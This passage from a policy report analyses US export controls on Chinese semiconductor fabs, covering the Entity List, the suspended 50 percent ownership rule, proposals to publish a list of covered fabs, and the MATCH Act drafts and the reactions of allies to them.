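The US government withdrew that status in 2025 and moved both companies to annual licences from 2026. The Korean journalist 권 (2026) reported on 9 December, in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*, that the companies had not yet received approval to bring in equipment in 2027. An industry expert told 권 that the fabs do not make the companies' most advanced products but need constant upgrades to keep costs down. A one-year approval is awkward for such upgrades if a machine takes more than a year to order, build and install.

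The fab control's presumption of approval for Korean companies hasn't guaranteed quick decisions. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said US officials had held up approval for equipment to expand production in Dalian. The delay also affected plans for new plants in the United States. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would exempt existing Korean-owned plants from its new restrictions, but according to 권, those plants would still need annual permission.

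When the Korean fabs lost their status, their suppliers lost a published authorisation and now depend on the terms of a licence. The withdrawal did not put the fabs on the Entity List or make them restricted parties like SMIC, and nothing about their chips changed that day.

### Companies owned by listed companies

An Entity List entry has traditionally covered only the company it names. A listed chipmaker could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and suppliers could sell to it unless another rule applied. The United States added YMTC to the list in 2022, for example, but did not add its subsidiary XMC until two years later.

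On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule to close this gap. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Suppose SMIC owns 30 percent of a new fab company, another listed company owns 25 percent and a city government owns the rest. The listed parties' combined stake is 55 percent, so the rule would cover the new company. If the other listed company owned only 15 percent, the total would be 45 percent and the rule would not apply.

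The rule also applies through chains of companies. If SMIC owns 60 percent of Company A, the rule covers A. If A owns 50 percent of Company B, the rule covers B as well, even though SMIC's share of B's profits would be only 30 percent (60 percent of 50 percent).

BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that the suspension was for one year and followed trade talks between the United States and China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS has extended it until 10 January 2027.

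For now, majority ownership by a listed company does not by itself create an Entity List licence requirement, although suppliers still have to watch for hidden users. Unless BIS acts again, the 50 percent rule will return in January. A supplier with an order for delivery in March therefore has good reason to find out now who owns the customer.

The rule would cover only some of the fabs missing from the lists. It would automatically cover a SMIC subsidiary, but not a company that Huawei controls through loans, shared managers or friendly shareholders. It would cover CXMT only if listed parties owned at least half of it.

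### What a supplier can conclude from each list

| Where the supplier finds the customer | What this tells the supplier | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, with Footnote 5 | The committee linked the company to advanced chips, or to a risk of making them. The Entity List rules replace the main fab requirements. | Which of the company's buildings make advanced chips |
| Entity List, without Footnote 5 | Sales of the goods in the entry need a licence. | Whether the company has a covered fab, which may create a separate licence requirement |
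| Military end-user list | The company counts as a military end user, so goods specified in the military rule need a licence. | What chips the company makes, if any |
| Validated end-user list | Approved goods can go to the named site without an individual licence. | Whether the site makes advanced chips, and how long the approval will last |
| None of these lists | No restriction applies through a named entry. | Whether the fab is covered |

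A fab may be missing from the Entity List because officials examined it and found that it makes only older chips. Officials may never have examined it, or they may have decided to list it and then withheld the name. BIS may have sent private letters instead of listing it, or the fab may belong to an unlisted subsidiary. BIS does not publish decisions not to list a company, so a supplier can't tell which explanation applies.

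If a new company opened a fab in early 2026, its absence from the list in mid-November was no evidence about the fab's chips, because the government had added no companies in that time. The absence of an older fab's owner might be slightly more informative, since the committee had more opportunities to list it. But CXMT's absence shows that even a large, well-known company can stay off the list for reasons unrelated to its technology.

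Absence from the validated end-user list means even less, because few companies have ever been on it. A fab that has lost its validated status may be worth checking again, but the Korean withdrawals show that a fab can lose the status without changing what it makes.

A seller that finds no match for a fab on these lists still doesn't know that the fab makes only older chips. If it sells 3B991 parts, it needs better evidence before it can ship without a licence.

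## Should the government publish a list of covered factories?

Three months after the October 2022 rule, American chipmakers asked BIS for a list of covered fabs. BIS has said it would like to name more fabs, but that suppliers must still check the ones it hasn't named.

### The request and the replies

In its January 2023 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to add a list of covered fabs to the part of the EAR that contains its other lists. The model was the military end-user list, which BIS had created after exporters complained about an earlier knowledge test. That list only gives examples, but the association wanted an exclusive one "if possible", meaning that any unlisted fab would be outside the control. It accepted that BIS would have to revise the list as fabs started or stopped making advanced chips.

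Later that month, Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former BIS official, proposed a compromise in which BIS would publish a partial list and update it regularly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Issue Restricted Fab Facility List Similar to MEU List*. He said many companies already knew which big fabs were off limits but needed help with smaller ones, some of which might be doing restricted research. He predicted that the government would respond, "No, industry, you tell us."

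The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was more receptive in October 2023, saying it generally shared the industry's preference for naming companies on the Entity List over relying on end-use controls. But it said the names would not be exhaustive, so exporters would still have to check companies that were not named. As examples of its approach, BIS cited 28 entities it had named in October 2022 for their involvement with supercomputers or advanced computing, and 13 newly listed developers of AI models and AI chips. The commenters had asked about factories, but BIS did not identify any in its reply.

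Tim Mooney, who worked on regulatory policy at BIS, told an advisory committee meeting in January 2024 that BIS "probably never will get to an exhaustive list" of the facilities that concern it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Less Unintended Effects From Chip Controls* (2024). But he called naming facilities "much more effective" and easier for exporters, and said BIS was working on more names.

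BIS published some of those names in December 2024, when it announced that it was adding "key semiconductor fabrication facilities" to the Entity List. In its November 2026 rule on remote computing, BIS again left much of the checking to companies by requiring data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership.

### What suppliers would gain

The association mainly argued that a list would save companies "untold hours" of checking. It gave no estimate, but the saving could be large. In a hypothetical case where 400 suppliers each spend 10 hours on each of the same 50 fabs, they spend 200,000 hours in total. BIS could spend 200 hours on each fab, 20 times as long as any one supplier, and finish in 10,000 hours.

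A partial list would save much less. If BIS named 15 of the 50 fabs, suppliers would still have to spend 140,000 hours checking the other 35. Those 35 would probably include the hardest cases, since BIS would find it easiest to name the fabs everyone already knows about.

The benefit also depends on what the supplier sells. If BIS names a fab whose node was unknown, a seller of Category 3B machine parts saves some research but still needs a licence. A seller of EAR99 pump oil is worse off, because it now knows that the fab is advanced and can no longer ship without a licence. A partial list of covered fabs would therefore make more shipments require a licence and exempt none. BIS may consider that an advantage, but the industry was hoping for a different result.

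A public list would give competing suppliers the same information about the named fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) told BIS that companies with similar products were liable to read unclear rules differently, which could distort the market. This is plausible, but the association did not say how often it happens or how many sales it affects. A list would also help only with disagreements about facts. Two firms that disagree about whether "development" includes a prototype line would still disagree about an unlisted fab.

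Small suppliers have the most to gain from a public list, because they can't afford satellite images or a research team. But a supplier can use the list only if it knows where its goods are going. An Ohio seal maker whose products pass through three other companies can't look up a fab it has never heard of. It would still benefit if the companies closer to the fab checked the list.

Publishing the names would also make enforcement easier, because a seller could hardly plead ignorance about a fab that BIS had named. The association warned that even well-intentioned companies may restrict too little because they can't understand the rules.

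There is some evidence for this argument. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were major customers of the big toolmakers under the catch-all control until BIS named them. But listing them also changed the legal requirements, so nobody can tell how much effect publishing their names alone would have had.

Allied governments, which have fewer staff to investigate Chinese companies, could use the list too. But listing a factory has no legal effect in another country unless that country has a control that applies to it. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2024 that allied governments had no equivalent to the Entity List or to the US end-use controls. It also said that companies from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could supply advanced Chinese fabs with equipment that was not on their governments' control lists. If so, a foreign toolmaker could lawfully sell to a fab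 on the American list, as long as the machine was outside US jurisdiction.

### The objections

The most common objection is that fabs change faster than the government can update a list. For example, The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reported in April 2026 that Hua Hong's website still described its Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm site, despite the reported 7 nm research there. A list based on the website would have been wrong. The legal definition can also change. When BIS revised its DRAM thresholds in January 2025, a list of memory fabs could have become out of date even if none of the fabs had changed.

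Like a public list, suppliers' own research goes out of date, and one agency can update a list more easily than 400 companies can each update their own files. The objection that a public list would become outdated therefore depends on how often BIS would update it. The long gap in Entity List additions is a reason to doubt that BIS would do so often.

Suppliers might also treat a fab's absence from the list as permission to sell. BIS could warn that the list is incomplete, as it does for military end users, but suppliers would find that warning harder to take seriously as the list became more complete. Suppose 30 of 100 Chinese fabs are covered. If BIS names only 5 of them, 25 of the 95 unlisted fabs are covered, or about 26 percent. If it names 28, only 2 of the 72 unlisted fabs are covered, or about 3 percent.

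In the second case, a supplier would have good reason to treat a fab's absence from the list as evidence that it makes only older chips. The supplier would still be wrong about two fabs, possibly the two that had worked hardest to hide their advanced chip production. Some suppliers that sold to SwaySure and the others before BIS listed them may have relied on absence from a list, but others may have looked further and found nothing.

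Owners can also change names or divide a business among several companies. The evidence for this objection is better, at least for companies. McGuire told Congress that "entity-based measures alone cannot keep pace" with China's building programme and complicated corporate structures. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, reported that the sponsors of the MATCH Act also blamed front companies and subsidiaries for letting China get around the controls.

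A fab is much harder to disguise than a trading company. Its owner can register a new name in a few days but can't easily move a clean room full of machines. If BIS listed the building's address, the restriction would also apply to any new owner. Listing addresses would therefore solve most of the problem of companies changing their names, but an owner could still put advanced production in a new building, and goods ordered for an unlisted site could end up at a listed one.

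Publication might also reveal what US intelligence knows. Fab 8A, the other Hua Hong site in the April 2026 letters, did not appear on the company's website. If the government had put it on a public list, Hua Hong would have learned that American officials knew about the site and suspected its purpose. There is no public evidence that a listing has exposed an intelligence source, but such evidence would probably be secret.

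With a partial list, the government could protect intelligence by leaving sensitive sites off, or by waiting to add them until it had public evidence about them. It couldn't do either with an exclusive list, because any site left off would be legal to supply. Concern about intelligence is therefore a strong reason against an exclusive list but a weak one against a partial list.

Finally, naming a fab may provoke China or encourage lobbying. The evidence on retaliation is thin. After the November 2026 rule on remote computing, China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But that rule did not name fabs, so China evidently objects to broad controls as well. A named company may have more reason to fight back, but The Standard noted that the private Hua Hong letters could also increase tension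 before President Trump's planned meeting with President Xi in May.

Lobbying is a more serious concern, if CSIS is right that commercial interests kept CXMT off the December 2024 list. A published procedure with deadlines and technical criteria would make such an omission easier to notice, but it wouldn't stop a government from leaving out a company to protect a trade deal. A catch-all control is less vulnerable because it applies to a fab even if officials can't agree to name it. Replacing the catch-all with an exclusive list would remove that protection.

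### Who pays for mistakes

With a list, the government can miss an advanced fab, which then gets supplies the policy was supposed to stop, or it can restrict an older fab and block harmless trade. The designs below differ mainly in who bears the consequences of each mistake.

| Design | If the government misses an advanced fab | If it wrongly restricts an older fab |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive list | The policy fails, but suppliers have broken no rule | The fab and its suppliers lose trade until the name comes off |
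| Non-exhaustive list | Suppliers still have to find out and may be liable | The same as for an exclusive list |
| List of cleared older-node fabs | The policy fails if suppliers may rely on a mistaken clearance | Uncleared fabs and sellers of Category 3 goods lose trade |
| Confidential list | Suppliers still have to find out, and some get less help than others | The fab may not know why its orders have stopped |
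| Advisory opinion with a time-limited safe harbour | The policy fails until the opinion expires | The supplier that asked loses the sale or applies for a licence |

The non-exhaustive list is closest to current policy. Its weakness is that suppliers remain responsible for the fabs that BIS has not identified, which are the ones they most need help with. Mistaken entries may also stay on the list for a long time if BIS uses the Entity List's procedure, since removing a name takes a unanimous vote.

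### A list of cleared fabs

A list of older-node fabs would help sellers of chipmaking parts more. If BIS cleared a fab, every supplier could know immediately that it made only older chips, and a seller of 3B991 parts could ship there without a licence.

BIS has never published such a list for ordinary Chinese fabs, but it has some experience with similar schemes, such as the validated end-user programme and the licence exception for restricted fabrication facilities (described in Faegre Drinker, 2024).

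BIS can also withdraw a clearance, as it did with the Korean fabs' validated status. BIS called that arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). A list that cleared Chinese-owned fabs would probably attract a stronger version of the same criticism.

BIS replaced this status with a licence that also shifts work from suppliers to fabs. According to a government notice for exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79*, the fab applies for the licence itself and then shows it to its suppliers. The fab can best provide the evidence because it knows what it makes. A clearance scheme could work the same way. The fab would submit its process details and construction plans, and perhaps let inspectors in.

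A fab that refused would stay off the list. This would pressure owners to be open, but it could also punish an older fab that had commercial or political reasons to keep its process secret. Some Chinese fabs might buy their parts from a Japanese or Chinese supplier instead.

### A confidential list

A confidential list would let the government warn suppliers without publicly revealing what it knows. The April 2026 letters about Hua Hong did this on a small scale. Officials sent them to at least a handful of companies, and sources believed that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were among them. But newspapers reported the letters a week later, and the three companies' shares closed between 3.1 and 5.8 percent lower that day.

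The list becomes much harder to keep secret as more people receive it. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the list has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret with ten recipients and less than a 1 percent chance with 500. The government would therefore have to choose between keeping the list secret and sending it to the small suppliers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had already complained about private letters that allowed exports. According to media reports it cited, BIS sent letters in 2022 to four multinational-owned fabs in China, authorising exports to them for a year. The association said suppliers couldn't be sure what the letters allowed and asked for a public licence instead. Letters that forbid exports cause the same confusion for companies that don't receive one, especially if they read about the letters in the news.

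The Senate's text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) takes secrecy further. Officials would send Congress a list of covered facilities every year but tell the public only that they had sent it.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties for a wrong conclusion if it followed certain steps in good faith. For fabs, it could start with an advisory opinion. A supplier would tell BIS which building it wanted to supply, what it had learned about the chips made there and whether the owner planned an upgrade. If BIS agreed that the building made only older chips, the supplier could ship there for a fixed period. The protection would end early if the supplier learned something that contradicted the opinion.

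BIS already issues advisory opinions, and it has set a time limit in a related scheme. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, had trouble telling which chips were meant for AI data centres. In January 2025 BIS gave them additional procedures for checking, and said it was responding to requests from the public. One procedure distinguishes "approved" chip designers from "authorized" ones, which lose their status 180 days after applying for approval, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The scheme also includes quarterly reporting.

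These procedures are not permanent either. Morrison Foerster reported that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways foundries can clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. BIS may therefore narrow a safe harbour after a company has built its compliance system around it.

BIS would also need enough staff to answer requests for opinions. If 400 suppliers each asked about 20 fabs, it would have to write 8,000 opinions and, if each expired after 180 days, renew them about twice a year. It has only a few hundred employees for all its work. BIS could avoid most of this effort by letting every supplier rely on the same opinion about a given building. It would then have to publish the opinions, which together would amount to a list of cleared fabs with expiry dates.

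### A fab that changes six months after an update

Suppose a fab is making planar 28 nm chips on 1 January, when BIS makes its annual update to the list. On 1 July the fab quietly starts making 14 nm chips in the same building. A public teardown reveals the change on 1 October, but BIS doesn't update its list until the following January. Two American firms supply the fab on the 15th of every month, one with 3B991 parts and the other with EAR99 pump oil.

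If fabs convert at random times, an annual list will be out of date for an average of six months after each conversion, even if officials notice every conversion immediately. A quarterly list would be out of date for about six weeks.

With an exclusive list, both firms can lawfully make all six shipments between July and December. The October teardown makes no difference, because the fab isn't on the list. BIS could shorten the gap with emergency additions or private notices, but suppliers would then have to watch for those as well and could rely less on the list itself.

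With a non-exhaustive list, the catch-all control still applies. The first three shipments go to an advanced fab without either firm knowing it. The oil seller is in a fairly strong position if it saw no warning signs. The parts seller has to show that it had good grounds to think the fab made only older chips, so its records matter a lot. Once the firms learn about the teardown, both need a licence. A non-exhaustive list therefore stops the last three shipments, which an exclusive list would allow, but the firms bear the legal risk for the first three.

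If the fab was on a cleared list, the result depends on the list's terms. Suppliers that can rely on the list until the next update can ship until January. If their protection ends when they learn of a change, they have to stop in October, and the government accepts the consequences of the first three shipments. BIS could also require the fab to report any upgrade in advance and withdraw its clearance if it didn't. That would put some of the risk on the only party that knew about the conversion in July. A fab that is secretly moving into advanced production may not care much about a reporting duty, but it would want to keep its supply of parts.

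A confidential list works best if officials find out before the public does. Suppose they learn of the conversion in August and write to the parts seller on 1 September, but not to the oil seller. The parts seller stops after two shipments. The oil seller makes its third shipment in September and hears about the fab only in October. If officials know only what newspapers have reported, a confidential list works no faster than a public one.

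The effect of a 180-day safe harbour depends on when it began. An opinion dated 1 January expires on 30 June, the day before the conversion, so the supplier has to request a new opinion and the fab has to account for its plans. An opinion dated 1 April lasts until 28 September and protects shipments in July, August and September. The worst case is an opinion issued just before the conversion, which could protect nearly six months of supplies if nobody discovered the change.

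Fab 6 was a real case of a fab changing in this way, and the private letters came relatively early, months before Huali's target date for its first 7 nm capacity. An exclusive list of fabs already in advanced production might not have included Fab 6 at that point. A cleared list could have been worse, because if BIS had cleared Fab 6 based on the company's own description, it would have told every supplier that the fab was a 28/22 nm site. Before clearing a fab like this, BIS would need to see the production line or have someone it trusted see it.

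## Would controls on whole companies or whole countries work better?

The US government could avoid judging each fab by restricting every site of a named company, or by banning a type of machine throughout China. It already restricts some named companies through the Entity List and requires a licence for some advanced chipmaking machines sent anywhere in China. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would extend both approaches and push American allies to adopt them.

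### What each control asks of a supplier

Under a company-wide control, the supplier has to find out who owns or runs the customer's factory, but not what the factory makes. Under a country-wide control on a machine, the supplier needs to know only the machine's specifications and destination, unless the control exempts some customers.

| Control | What the supplier must find out | Effect on trade in older chips | What the control misses |
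|---|---|---|---|
| Fab by fab | Which building will use the goods, and what it makes | Small, if suppliers judge correctly | Advanced fabs that suppliers misjudge |
| Every site of a named company | Whether the customer belongs to that company | The company's older fabs lose supplies too | Advanced fabs of other companies |
| One type of tool, country-wide | Whether the item fits the description | Older fabs can't buy the tool either | Everything else a fab buys, such as pump oil |

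Suppose a Chinese chipmaker has ten fabs, three of them advanced, and each buys $20 million of American supplies a year. A control on only the advanced fabs would affect $60 million of sales, while a control on the whole company would affect $200 million, including $140 million for fabs that make only older chips. BIS could reduce that loss by licensing supplies for the older fabs, as it sometimes does for SMIC's 200 mm plants, but it would then have to determine which fabs are advanced.

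The damage from a country-wide ban depends on which tools it covers. Since most tools suit both old and new processes, a ban on everything an advanced fab uses would also cut older fabs off from most American equipment. A ban on a few tools that Chinese companies can't make would do less damage but could still hold back advanced fabs, because a fab can't finish a chip if one essential step is missing.

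### McGuire's argument

The main argument for broader controls, which McGuire made in his testimony to Congress, is that officials who list one company at a time can't keep up with China's building programme and its chipmakers' complicated corporate structures. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, for example, bought heavily from toolmakers until BIS listed them.

Part of the delay is due to policy, though. The administration held off on listing companies that officials had already flagged, and faster investigations would not have changed that. If Congress wrote a ban into law, officials would have less room to delay. This is a reason to favour the MATCH Act even if China's building programme slows down.

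McGuire's argument is stronger for machines than for supplies. Only a few companies make advanced chipmaking machines, and they know where they install them. A country-wide ban on valves or solvents would affect far more sellers, and Chinese fabs could often buy substitutes elsewhere. Even for machines, a ban could end some lawful trade, because some of the immersion lithography machines that China buys may go to 28 nm fabs.

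### Which sites the MATCH Act would cover

BIS updated its chip controls every year from 2022, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted no substantive update since December 2024. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April, and a similar bill followed in the Senate on 13 April.

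Under the House bill, a site is a "covered facility" if it meets either a production test or a company test. A site meets the production test if it is in China or another "country of concern" and makes advanced-node chips, as the EAR define them. It meets the company test if it has certain links to a restricted company, even if it makes only simple chips.

The restricted companies include the chipmakers SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and Hua Hong, as well as every Chinese company that makes or develops chipmaking equipment. BIS had left CXMT and Hua Hong out of its December 2024 listings, so in this respect the bill goes further than BIS did.

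The House bill covers any site that a restricted company owns, controls or has ever owned, as well as sites that share an owner with it or manufacture at its direction. It applies the same test to the company's subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. It also covers any organisation that has a joint venture, joint research agreement, technology transfer agreement or similar arrangement with a restricted company.

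The Senate bill has the same list of partners but leaves out past ownership and manufacturing at a company's direction. If Hua Hong sold an old factory to an independent maker of car chips, the House bill would still cover the factory, but the Senate bill probably would not.

The Senate's production test also differs in that it depends on where the fab's owner has its headquarters, not on where the fab is. It would include a Chinese company's advanced fab in Malaysia but not a Korean company's advanced fab in China, while the current rule does the reverse.

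### Who is an affiliate?

The company test would remove most of the uncertainty about the five chipmakers' own factories. A seller of pump oil to Hua Hong would no longer have to find out which Hua Hong building was developing a 7 nm process, because the controls would cover all of them.

The links to other companies are much harder to check. Neither April bill defines "affiliate" or sets a minimum shareholding for common ownership. If a city government has invested in both Hua Hong and a maker of simple power chips, the two might count as commonly owned. BIS's suspended 50 percent rule is narrower, but a supplier that knows the shareholdings can calculate whether it applies.

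Research agreements are even harder for a supplier to discover, because companies often keep them confidential. A supplier can learn about a fab's process from a teardown or from its own engineers, but neither will reveal a contract between the fab's owner and a Chinese toolmaker.

The partner clause could also catch companies that Congress probably did not have in mind. Take a Korean chipmaker that develops an etching process jointly with a Chinese toolmaker. The agreement would make the Korean company a partner of a restricted company, and the company test would then cover its factories. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs from the production test, but the company test has no such exemption and no limit on location. (The House's partner clause also refers to the wrong paragraph, one that defines "export", so the drafting was evidently hurried.)

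Company-wide coverage would make it easier for a supplier to know when to refuse a sale, but harder to know when a sale is lawful. To ship without a licence, the supplier would have to make sure that neither test applies. If 20 of its 100 Chinese customers belonged to the five chipmakers, it could stop investigating what those 20 make. For the other 80, it would have to find out whom they work with as well as what they make.

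### A list that suppliers may not see

A published list of covered facilities would solve much of this problem. The Act does require officials to write a list, but they would send it to committees in Congress, and only the Senate bill requires a public notice that they have sent it. Both April bills would give officials 60 days to review all covered facilities and tools, and would require them to repeat the review every year.

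By day 150, officials would have to issue regulations restricting the covered facilities in countries of concern. They could name the facilities in those regulations or add the owners to the Entity List. But the bills would also let officials describe the facilities without naming them, as BIS does now. Suppliers would then have to work out which factories were covered, even though the government had already identified them to Congress.

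### The tool ban

The Act would also ban exports of certain tools to all of China. The ban would cover tools and components that no country of concern makes both in large numbers and to the market leader's standard. Both April bills list some that officials must include, such as immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching equipment (which etches at very low temperatures) and cobalt deposition equipment.

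Under the Senate bill, the general test no longer applies if manufacturers in the countries of concern can meet 75 percent of those countries' demand with comparable tools. For example, if fabs there need 100 of a certain type of cleaning machine and local companies can supply 60 comparable ones, officials can ban exports of that type. If local companies can supply 80, officials need another ground for a ban, such as an existing licence requirement for the machine.

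This ban would make compliance much simpler for the maker of an immersion machine, which would not have to know what chips its customer makes. A company that sells parts would still have to know which machine the parts were for. Because oil is not a chipmaking tool, a seller of pump oil would gain nothing and would still have to work out whether its customer was a covered facility.

The ban exempts a fab that exists when the Act becomes law, as long as a company from outside the countries of concern still owns and operates it. Samsung's fab in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi should qualify. It is less clear whether a new building on the same campus would qualify, because BIS currently treats each building as a separate facility. A fab would lose its exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company.

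### Repairs and the deadline for allies

Both April bills would restrict servicing at covered facilities, including remote help, software updates and training. Companies would need a licence for this work, and officials would refuse to grant one. Since American toolmakers have already stopped this work at advanced Chinese fabs, the bills would mainly affect companies from allied countries.

A servicing ban can reduce production on machines that a fab already owns, which a ban on new sales can't do. It would also affect older chips. Under the company test, a Dutch engineer might be unable to repair a machine at a SMIC plant that has never made an advanced chip.

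The United States would first ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, it would extend its own controls to exports from any allied supplier country that had not done so, although officials could postpone this once by up to 90 days. The House bill requires officials to list the countries that did not adopt matching controls. The Senate bill requires them to certify for each such country that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would harm US security.

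The bills would use every available ground for US jurisdiction to control foreign machines. A machine could be covered if it contained any amount of controlled US content, or a chip made with US equipment. Officials could also restrict American components, for example by stopping a US company from supplying a light source for a Dutch lithography machine bound for China.

### How the House changed the bill

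Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee vote on 22 April. In June he proposed adding another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defence bill.

| | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April | House amendment, June |
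|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for covered facilities | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Names Huawei and Hua Hong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Covers research partners | Yes | Yes | No | No |
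| Who receives the list | Congress | Congress, with a public notice that it was sent | Congress, possibly with a classified annex | Congress, and officials may keep the yearly report confidential |
| Expires | After five years | No expiry date | After five years | After five years |

The substitute removed most of the uncertainty about affiliates by dropping the clause on partners. It still covers every Chinese toolmaker, and it covers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT if US controls on users or uses applied to them on 1 January 2026. The drafters named the January 2025 rule that widened the DRAM definition, so they were probably thinking of CXMT, which was not on the Entity List.

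However, the wording doesn't make clear whether those controls need to have applied to the company or to the particular site. If it means the company, all of CXMT's factories are covered. If it means the site, a supplier has to ask what each factory makes, as suppliers do now. Huawei and Hua Hong sites would be covered only if they made advanced chips or belonged to a toolmaker.

If officials examined a company and left it off the list because they decided it had no key facility, the substitute would also require them to explain their reasoning to Congress and certify that the government had no information to the contrary. This would make it harder to omit a company for commercial reasons, though only Congress would see the explanation.

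Both later House texts would have officials send is-informed letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers when the United States extended its controls to those companies. The letters would describe the new controls and the penalties but would not have to identify the covered factories. Suppliers of ordinary chemicals would not receive letters.

Baumgartner's June version required officials to consult allies during the review. It also let officials submit the yearly report, including the list of facilities, in confidence, and required the committees to keep any report submitted that way from becoming public. It was the least helpful of the four texts to suppliers hoping to see the list.

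### The 2027 defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By late August the Act was part of the Senate's version of the defence bill. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that three conservative groups were urging House leaders to include it in the final bill.

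On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes three chip measures, one of which is the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

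McGuire told them that the Act was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies are currently allowed to sell to China. That suggests lawmakers weakened the tool ban less than the broad company test, though they may have changed other details since June.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include them. Support had grown after a hearing about whether Nvidia's chief executive had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China. The hearing did little to settle how the government should identify fabs.

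### Objections from abroad

In July, as the Senate was preparing to add the Act to its defence bill, China called the American measures a danger to supply chains worldwide (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit for older chips. A control on every SMIC factory would also restrict plants that make chips for cars and household appliances, and some of their customers are not Chinese.

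The exemption for existing fabs removes the most serious threat to Samsung and SK Hynix, but they would still need annual permission. They would also have less freedom to build new fabs in China or sell their existing ones to Chinese buyers.

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the immersion machines that the Act would ban, has more to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. ASML expected about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

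Dassen's argument is plausible, because a Chinese fab that can't buy an ASML machine has more reason to buy a worse Chinese one and help its maker improve it. But China was already trying to replace foreign equipment, and ASML didn't estimate how much a ban would speed this up. The ban could still be worthwhile if Chinese machines took many years to catch up.

In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the Dutch government thinks the Act goes too far and would put European industry at a disadvantage. The government has some grounds for complaint, because the later House texts forbid officials to grant allies extra time in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, but offer allied companies no similar protection.

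Supporters can reply that American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argued that the United States must rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China. If allied companies can still sell and repair machines that American companies can't, a US ban mostly moves the business abroad. This is a good reason to seek common controls, but it doesn't show that threatening allies with a deadline is the best way to get them.

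The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington in December to lobby against the ban, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). ASML's shares fell more than 3 percent on 9 December. The company said the effect on its business would depend heavily on coordination between governments and how officials implemented the law, according to trend's *ASML besorgt über Verschärfung der US-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

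## How do other governments control exports to unlisted chip factories?

The allies that face a deadline under the MATCH Act already require licenses to export advanced chipmaking machines. They also have catch-all controls, but these concern weapons and armed forces. None of the catch-alls in the European Union, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan applies merely because a factory makes advanced chips, so a Dutch or Japanese supplier can usually ship unlisted goods to a Chinese fab without finding out what the fab makes.

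### The European Union and the Netherlands

The 27 EU countries share one regulation on dual-use exports. Goods not on its control list still need a licence if they are for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They also need one if they are components for military goods that left the EU without permission.

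An exporter needs a licence if its government has told it that the goods may be for one of these uses. If the exporter learns this on its own, it generally has to tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. Under the US rule, an exporter that knows of such a use needs a licence even if the government hasn't told it so.

EU countries can also choose to require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. Sixteen require one, including Italy, Sweden and, in part, Belgium, according to a 2026 notice on national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The Netherlands, Germany and France are among the eleven that do not. A Swedish exporter with doubts about a customer therefore has a stricter duty than a Dutch one, but both are looking for signs of weapons work.

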